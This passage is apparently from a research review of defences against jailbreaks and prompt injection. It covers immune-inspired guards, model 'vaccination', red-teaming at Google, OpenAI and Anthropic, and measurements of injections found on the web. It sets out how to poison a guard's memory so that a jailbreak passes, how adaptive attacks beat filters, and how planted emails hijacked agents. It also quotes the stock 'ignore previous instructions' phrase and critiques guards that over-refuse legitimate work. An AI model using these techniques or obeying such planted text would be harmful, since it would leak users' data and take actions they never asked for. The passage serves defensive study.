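A detection rate of 0.19 gives an F1 score of 0.32, which matches the published score for Zulu on Llama 2. A guard that blocked every prompt would score 100 per cent on both detection rate and F1.

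A separate test did include harmless prompts, from three public collections. Leng and colleagues report almost no false alarms on these prompts and about 85 per cent accuracy on jailbreaks the guard hadn't seen before. This is better evidence that the guard can tell attacks from ordinary requests, though two of the collections together contain only 300 harmless prompts.

### What the memory contributes

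Leng and colleagues also switched off parts of the guard. The attack figures for the full system match those for Llama 2, so that was presumably the protected model:

| Version | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DrAttack | Base64 | Zulu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 76% | 95% | 72% | 55% | 0% | 3% | 50.2% |
| Agents only | 93% | 96% | 57% | 75% | 88% | 16% | 70.8% |
| Both | 99% | 98% | 76% | 65% | 60% | 19% | 69.5% |

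They conclude that both parts are indispensable, citing the gain on PAIR. On average, however, the agents did slightly better without the memory. The Base64 results suggest that the memory's labels misled the agents. The memory labelled every encoded attack harmless, and the agents, which see that label, missed many attacks they would have caught on their own.

The memory may be more useful on other models. Without it, the agents, which always used GPT-4o mini, caught only 16 per cent of the Zulu prompts, yet the complete guard caught 92 per cent on Mistral. If the translations were the same for every model, the higher rate must be due to Mistral's hidden states. They may have revealed the harmful intent, or Mistral's memory may treat anything written in Zulu as an attack. Testing the guard on harmless Zulu questions would show which explanation is right.

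The extra agents make the guard slow. Leng and colleagues list 2.94 for it and 0.75 for Llama Guard in their efficiency table, apparently in seconds per prompt, but in their text they put the added delay at around ten seconds. The defender also has to send users' prompts to another company's model.

### Familiar attacks and an uninformed attacker

Leng and colleagues don't say what the memory held before the main test, so we can't tell from the results how the guard handles an attack unlike any it has stored. The six attacks use the same underlying questions, and all the Base64 prompts share a distinctive appearance. If the memory already held some of these prompts, or stored them during the test, the guard was partly recognising near-copies.

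Another experiment measured detection after one, five and ten rounds of attack. Detection rose when the guard could update its memory and stayed flat when it couldn't. This confirms that storing attacks helps against similar ones, which is also the main function of biological immune memory. However, the attacker never changed his method in response, and this kind of defence is most likely to fail against an attacker who does.

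None of the six attacks was designed to get past the memory. An attacker with a copy of the open model could compute its hidden states and search for a jailbreak that lies closer to the harmless average. The attacker would also have to fool the two agents, but the test provides little evidence of how hard that is. GCG and the other search methods developed their prompts against the open models, so they were only transfer attacks on GPT-4o mini. The filters in the 2025 re-test of language-model defences did badly against adaptive attacks, and there is no evidence yet that MAAG would do better.

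### Designs for agents that use tools

A guard that checks one prompt at a time can miss an attack that develops over hours, such as one on an assistant that reads mail, keeps notes and runs programs. Kaczmarek's *WiP: COG-IMMUNE* describes work in progress on an immune-inspired architecture for such assistants. It monitors signals continuously while the model runs and restricts what the model may do as the estimated risk rises. For example, an assistant might lose permission to send files at medium risk and be able only to read at high risk. The system also keeps compact records that reveal any tampering, for settings such as spacecraft, where human oversight is delayed and the communication link is weak.

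Kaczmarek proposes three measures: time-to-detect, time-to-contain and the unsafe-action rate. Suppose an assistant reads a malicious web page at minute 0 and sends out a confidential file at minute 3. The monitor notices at minute 4, and the system withdraws the assistant's permissions at minute 5. This would count as a success in a detection rate but as a failure in the unsafe-action rate. The measures suit the problem, but the abstract reports no results, only a plan for evaluating the system against jailbreaks, prompt injection and misuse of tools.

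Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose a larger design with six layers, from security hardware up to groups of agents that share defences. They acknowledge that the design is conceptual and that they haven't yet run large-scale experiments. They also claim it is the first biologically inspired defence built into an agent's own reasoning. *AgentAntibody* (2026) proposes an adaptive immune system against prompt injection and cites the original theory of clonal selection.

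### Vaccinating a model

Vaccination, or immunisation, means preparing a model for an attack before it happens. One threat is harmful fine-tuning, in which somebody with access to a model's weights, or to a service that retrains it, uses a few harmful examples to undo its refusals. A developer can prepare for this by disturbing the model's hidden states h during safety training and teaching it to refuse anyway:

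min over θ of [ max over e of L(θ, h + e) ], where e is no longer than ρ

This is adversarial training, with the change e applied inside the network instead of to pixels. The name and the broad idea of exposure to a weakened threat come from biology, but the mechanism is the usual min–max game. The limit ρ is also a weakness because it restricts only the simulated attacker, and a real attacker who holds the weights can keep training for as long as he likes.

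Shen and colleagues use "vaccine" much more broadly, for anything from a list of permitted tools to a change in the model's weights. One of their examples is a steering vector s, calculated from the difference between the model's hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts. The defender adds it while the model runs:

h ← h + αs

where α sets the strength. They state that vaccines which alter a model's internal processing are robust against attacks made through the prompt, but they don't test this. The 2025 re-test gives grounds for doubt, since adaptive attacks defeated two defences that retrain the model.

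The second threat is a malicious prompt that spreads as agents send one another messages or share notes. Here epidemiology does supply a mechanism. Shen and colleagues adapt a standard model of epidemics in which S is the share of agents open to infection and I the share already infected:

dI/dt = βSI − σI

β is the rate at which an infected agent passes on the prompt, and σ is the rate at which infected agents are cleaned up. The outbreak shrinks whenever S is below σ/β. If β is 0.8 an hour and σ is 0.2, that limit is 0.25, so immunising three-quarters of the agents stops the spread even though a quarter remain unprotected. If the vaccine protected each agent with a probability of only 80 per cent, the defender would have to treat 0.75/0.8, or 94 per cent.

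That last calculation assumes the vaccine fails independently in different agents. People's immune systems differ, but a company may run thousands of copies of one model, and a prompt that gets past the vaccine in one copy will probably get past it in most of the others. The defender would then have either nearly complete protection or almost none. Using several different language models would make the epidemic model more realistic and the defence stronger.

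The full set of equations also contains a mistake. Agents whose vaccination wears off leave the vaccinated group at a rate ωV, but no term returns them to the susceptible group. They therefore disappear from the model instead of becoming susceptible again, so anyone who used it to plan booster updates would underestimate the risk. Shen and colleagues did not fit any of these rates to data from real agents.

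### Poisoning the memory

Like Gupta's self-updating image detectors, a guard that learns from its inputs gives an attacker a way to train it. Suppose MAAG retrieves five stored prompts of each kind. In the two-dimensional example, the attacker wants to get a jailbreak at 60° past the memory. He first submits five harmless prompts at 40°. They are closer to the harmless average than to the attacks (0.77 against 0.64), and the agents find nothing wrong with them, so they may enter the long-term memory. When the jailbreak arrives, its five nearest harmless neighbours all point at 40°, and the comparison becomes

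cos(60° − 90°) = 0.87, and cos(60° − 40°) = 0.94

The memory now labels the jailbreak harmless. The number of entries the attacker needs depends on how many the guard retrieves, so a large memory does not prevent the attack. The agents could still catch the jailbreak, but the Base64 results suggest that a wrong label from the memory makes them less likely to catch it.

An attacker could also wrap questions about an ordinary subject in obvious jailbreak language until the guard associates the subject with attacks. The guard would then block other people's questions about it. Leng and colleagues intend the guard's short-term memory to prevent contamination, but the guard itself selects what to promote from it, and they don't test the memory against somebody trying to fill it.

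The available measurements concern agents' ordinary memories. Shen and colleagues cite an attack called MemMorph, in which three crafted records made an agent choose the wrong tool more than 70 per cent of the time. *MemShield* proposes a defence against groups of poisoned entries. The defence first checks who wrote the entries and when, because a burst of related entries from the same few accounts is suspicious even if each one looks innocent. A language model then reviews only the borderline groups. Judging entries one at a time worked badly, and it caught no poisoned entries when Mistral-7B was the judge.

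Simpler precautions may also help. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a tool that uses cryptographic hashes to detect unauthorised changes to an agent's memory and keeps snapshots so an operator can restore an earlier state. The tool caught 37 of 40 attacks in a small benchmark and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples. With so few samples, even a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 18 per cent would raise no false alarms about one time in 20.

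### When a guard blocks the unusual

Immunologists call an attack on the body's own tissue autoimmunity, and Shen and colleagues use the term for a defence that blocks legitimate actions. Their autoimmunity rate is the false-alarm rate for an agent's actions, and they suggest an upper limit of 1 to 5 per cent. For an agent that takes many steps, either limit is too generous. If a task needs 50 actions and the errors are independent, the chance that the guard interrupts it at least once is

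1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39 per cent, or 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92 per cent

The rate also depends on which harmless actions the defender tests. Shen and colleagues would draw them from a growing collection of the agent's normal behaviour, which probably contains few unusual but legitimate requests.

*MemShield* uses split-conformal prediction to give a statistical guarantee on its judge's false-alarm rate. For example, the defender might score 99 clean groups of entries and set the threshold at the 95th lowest score. A new clean group then has at most a 5 per cent chance of scoring higher, provided it comes from the same population as the first 99. But the guarantee covers only the average over all clean groups, so if 2 per cent of them came from people who write in an uncommon language, the judge could flag every one of those and still stay within the limit.

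The simplest novelty detector in Leng and colleagues' tests was a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a small language model finds improbable. It caught 95 per cent of the Base64 attacks on all five models, more than MAAG caught on three of them. It would presumably also reject a harmless encoded file that a programmer pasted in. MAAG's reviewing agent is instructed to treat needless refusals as errors, but also to prefer refusing when it is unsure whether a prompt is a jailbreak.

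Guard designs vary widely in how often they refuse legitimate requests. *AegisLLM*, another guard made of cooperating agents, refused 7.9 per cent of the prompts in PHTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. Comparable methods refused between 18 and 55 per cent. PHTest is deliberately difficult, so these rates would be lower in ordinary use. The immune-inspired guards need the same test, with harmless requests in Zulu and Base64 added.

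## What do systems in use show?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic attack their own assistants and train new versions on the attacks that succeed. Their accounts are the best evidence on how attacker–defender methods work in real products, although the companies do nearly all the measuring themselves. Two older systems used related methods to protect things other than machine-learning models. Police at Los Angeles airport scheduled patrols with a Stackelberg game, and an immune-inspired monitor watched for intrusions on a computer network. The security company Darktrace used vocabulary from immunology for a product called the Enterprise Immune System.

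### Google's attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models. In a typical test, a user asks the assistant to summarise an email or calendar entry in which an attacker has planted instructions. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the attacker the user's passport number or another secret. The attacker hasn't seen the user's conversation, so a single planted text has to work across 500 test conversations.

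Three automated attacks search for such a text. TAP rewrites it according to how close the assistant comes to the action the attacker wants. Actor-Critic has one model write the text and another suggest improvements. Beam Search adds random fragments and keeps those that help. At least one of the three succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in every scenario against Gemini 2.0 without defences. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to develop.

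Google then generated thousands of successful attacks and trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them and finish the user's task. These are the success rates of new attacks developed against each model, with a passport number as the target:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
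| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues give the average reduction as about 47 per cent, but that figure is the average fall in percentage points. But an attacker who can choose his method would use the most successful one. Against the calendar tool, which Google had left out of the training data, he would use TAP and still succeed 94.6 per cent of the time.

On 1,799 prompts containing older attacks, developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92 per cent to 18 per cent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks.

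In the calendar scenario, a simple warning reduced the attack success rate more than the training did. Telling Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate to 10.8 per cent, and using the warning with Gemini 2.5 cut it to 6.2 per cent. But the warning could also prevent a user from deliberately sharing private information, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it is too well suited to their simple tests. Those tests involve one extra action by the assistant, mostly use text, and rely on the same attack methods as the training.

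Google runs the attacks continuously against successive models but doesn't describe this as a game with an equilibrium. Game theory appears only in the survey of related work.

### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a "rapid response loop" for an assistant that operates a web browser. An attacking model generates an injection, receives a simulation of the assistant's response, including the assistant's private reasoning, and revises the attack. In one case, it planted an email that caused the assistant to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user asked for an out-of-office reply.

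OpenAI trained a new version of the assistant on such attacks and released it to all users. It published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. The company thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved".

Seven months later, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) described a larger OpenAI system and did call its starting point a "two-player game". The attacker, GPT-Red, trains at the same time as a varied group of defenders. It earns a reward for a valid attack that works, while a defender has to resist the attack and complete the user's task. A defender that abandons the task can fail even when the attack fails, so the game is not generally zero-sum.

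In controlled experiments on a smaller model, Wallace and colleagues found that a defender trained against a learning attacker became more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker, even when the fixed attacker could test and revise its attacks. Later versions of the attacker were also better against nearly every version of the defender. This suggests that training produced steady improvement and did not just repeat a cycle, which Balcan and colleagues proved can happen with linear classifiers. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks, so the full system uses several defenders.

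GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6, the product this work was meant to protect, was therefore not a player in the game. From one release to the next, OpenAI still repeats a cycle of attack and repair, with the game as part of the attacker's training. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that the public does not get an assistant that has learned to write attacks.

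The results vary greatly with the test. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are attacks typed into the conversation. In an exercise where GPT-Red could query the model and revise its attacks, fewer than 4 per cent of its injections hidden in outside material succeeded. But on particularly strong attacks and kinds of task held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say affect all their tests.

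An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself would be a harder test, and a real attacker can study a model after its release. GPT-Red is also limited to altering one tool response or a few files, and it has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks.

Outside the laboratory's simulations, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In a test against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found working attacks in 84 per cent of scenarios, while human testers found them in 13 per cent. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still come up with kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't.

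### Anthropic's filters, and the value of variety

To protect its browser assistant, Anthropic trains the model on simulated injections, scans incoming material with classifiers, and employs people to look for new attacks. It does not describe this as a game. Its automated attacker combines techniques known to work and gets 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded in 8.0 per cent of attempts on the model alone, 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. Most of the reduction therefore came from better classifiers and better handling of what they flagged.

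These percentages are the shares of attempts that succeeded. Anthropic made about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each figure, so 1.4 per cent is some 30 to 45 successes. Those successes could all have come from one environment, or they could have been spread across every environment, and a spread would be much worse for users facing a persistent attacker.

Anthropic's earlier results also depended heavily on the attack used. For the first version of the browser assistant, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the success rate on a set of four browser-specific attack types from 35.7 per cent to zero. What appear to be the same safeguards later let through 10.7 per cent of the adaptive attacker's attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.

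A newer model, Opus 5, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to Anthropic's own documentation, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero failures in 129 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.3 per cent. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

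A company that collects more successful attacks won't necessarily get a safer assistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a university experiment with two automated attackers on the same small model. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. After the model was retrained on the larger collection, as many as 19 of 40 test attacks succeeded, compared with 11 after retraining on the smaller one. A difference of eight could be chance, but the larger collection also gave worse results in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They suspect the larger collection was mostly the same few tricks reworded, much like the narrow range of attacks OpenAI saw with a single defender.

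### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

In 2007, police at Los Angeles airport began using ARMOR, a program from a team at the University of Southern California, to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. ARMOR treats the police as the leader in a Stackelberg game, the side that commits to a strategy first, because an attacker can watch their routine for weeks before acting. It sets the probability of each patrol in advance, then uses those probabilities to draw the daily schedule at random.

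Suppose there is one dog team for two terminals. An attack is worth 9 to the attacker at the busy terminal and 3 at the quiet one, and it fails if the dogs are there. If c is the probability that they are at the busy terminal, the best schedule makes both targets equally attractive:

9(1 − c) = 3c, so c = 0.75

The attacker's expected gain is 2.25 whichever terminal he attacks, so knowing the odds doesn't help him. The same is true when a defence chooses randomly between image classifiers. If the dogs instead spent half their time at each terminal, he would attack the busy one and his expected gain would be 4.5.

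ARMOR's designers used the payoffs in their own model to compare its schedules with simpler random ones, and the airport police gave favourable opinions. Neither shows that the schedules prevented attacks. Attacks on airports are too rare for a before-and-after comparison, and there was no similar airport without the program to compare against.

The airport game is also much easier to specify than an attack on a machine-learning model. An airport has a limited number of terminals and roads, and an attacker caught at a checkpoint can't try again. Someone attacking a chatbot can choose among practically unlimited prompts and often make hundreds of attempts. The airport example supports using mixed strategies when the list of targets is nearly complete and failure has serious consequences for the attacker, but neither condition holds for most models in this field.

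### An early network monitor and a modern product

Hofmeyr and Forrest (2000), in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, applied negative selection to traffic on a local network of about 50 computers. Their system, LISYS, represented each connection as a 49-bit string identifying the two computers and the service used. Each computer had its own detectors and discarded any that matched ordinary traffic during a trial period. A surviving detector raised an alarm only after several matches, which reduced false alarms from isolated unusual connections. If a person confirmed the alarm, the detector could become a longer-lasting memory detector.

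Hofmeyr and Forrest tested LISYS on recorded traffic and reported that it detected intrusions with few false alarms. Kim and Bentley got worse results a year later using 33 fields of network data. LISYS probably had the easier task, since computers on a small network tend to make the same connections every day, and many intrusions involve new ones.

A prompt injection need not create an unusual network connection. If a malicious email reaches an assistant through the usual mail server, LISYS would record the same 49 digits as for a harmless email. It might detect a later connection to the attacker's computer, but not if the assistant sent the stolen file through the same mail server. The recorded intruders also weren't trying to evade LISYS, so the test doesn't show how it would perform against adaptive attacks.

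Darktrace, a British company founded in 2013, marketed its Enterprise Immune System as learning a "pattern of life" for each user and device and flagging departures from it. The immune system is a fair analogy for that goal but doesn't identify the method. The description fits anomaly detection in general, which a product can do without random detectors, negative selection or affinity maturation. The company has emphasised machine learning and Bayesian statistics in its explanations.

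The comparisons by Stibor and colleagues and by Gupta and Dasgupta tested published algorithms, so they provide no independent evidence on Darktrace. Customers' accounts of attacks the product caught are not enough, because they leave out the attacks it missed and the time staff spent on false alarms. A useful test would run it beside ordinary anomaly detectors on the same network, against intruders who knew which systems were monitoring them, and report the rates of missed attacks and false alarms. Even then, the result would be about protecting networks. Such a product could detect a hijacked assistant sending files somewhere unusual, but it wouldn't make the assistant's model harder to fool.

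### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that attackers mostly use simple tactics and that researchers should pay more attention to what an attack costs. They could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusions and cites Apruzzese and colleagues' view that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model and no queries.

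Some supposedly real attacks were demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews examples mainly from ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. One problem it identifies is that academics attacked a production system without malice, so it is unclear who would want to do the same for gain.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a victim who finds an altered file usually can't tell how the attacker chose the changes. The attacker also doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that he could try random changes and keep whichever works best. Gradient attacks remain useful for finding out what a patient attacker might achieve, but they are little help in predicting how often anyone will try.

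Better counts now exist for prompt injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at language models. With two additional sources, they confirmed about 15,300 cases on 11,700 pages. 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the cases, and the most common was an instruction to ignore previous instructions and return random numbers. When they tried such injections on 13 models, at most 8 per cent worked, and 0.2 to 1.1 per cent worked when the page's structure was preserved.

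The search method helps explain why the attacks looked so crude. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases and close variants, then checked the matches. They would have missed a novel attack such as GPT-Red's imitation of a model's own reasoning, and a public web search can't find a malicious email sent to one company. The results show that crude injections are already in circulation, but they don't rule out skilled ones.

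### Different motives, and a different idea of normal

Many people who plant these instructions don't have the goals that attackers have in the games. In the main web sample, the site's own operator was responsible for 80.6 per cent of cases. Khodayari and colleagues counted roughly 4,000 prompts meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 meant to identify AI visitors, compared with 1,500 meant to manipulate someone's reputation. A site owner who wants a bot to go away gains nothing from stealing a passport number. Attacking also takes the owner almost no effort, since one server setting can add the instruction to thousands of pages.

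A defender who trains against a thief will probably resist many of these cruder prompts too, but she can't use a game with the thief's payoffs to predict how often they will appear. She also can't work out from their frequency how much protection is worthwhile, because one stolen password can do far more harm than thousands of poor summaries. The sample contained about eight affected pages per million. If every error did the same harm, almost any loss of ordinary accuracy would seem to outweigh the benefit of protection at that rate.

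When attacks are this rare, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent raises over a thousand false alarms for every injection it catches. Google tested a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, at that false-alarm rate, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. TAP and Actor-Critic generate attacks in ordinary language, so their text doesn't look improbable.

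Whether an instruction is abnormal often depends on how it relates to the user's request. "Send this letter to the chief executive" is a normal instruction from the user but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email. The university team whose experiment Help Net Security reported built PIPETTE, a defence based on this difference. It rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and trains the assistant to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard injections succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Attackers who kept revising their injections for about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10 per cent of 40 tasks chosen for their weakness. One hardened model completed 64.95 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86 per cent before hardening.
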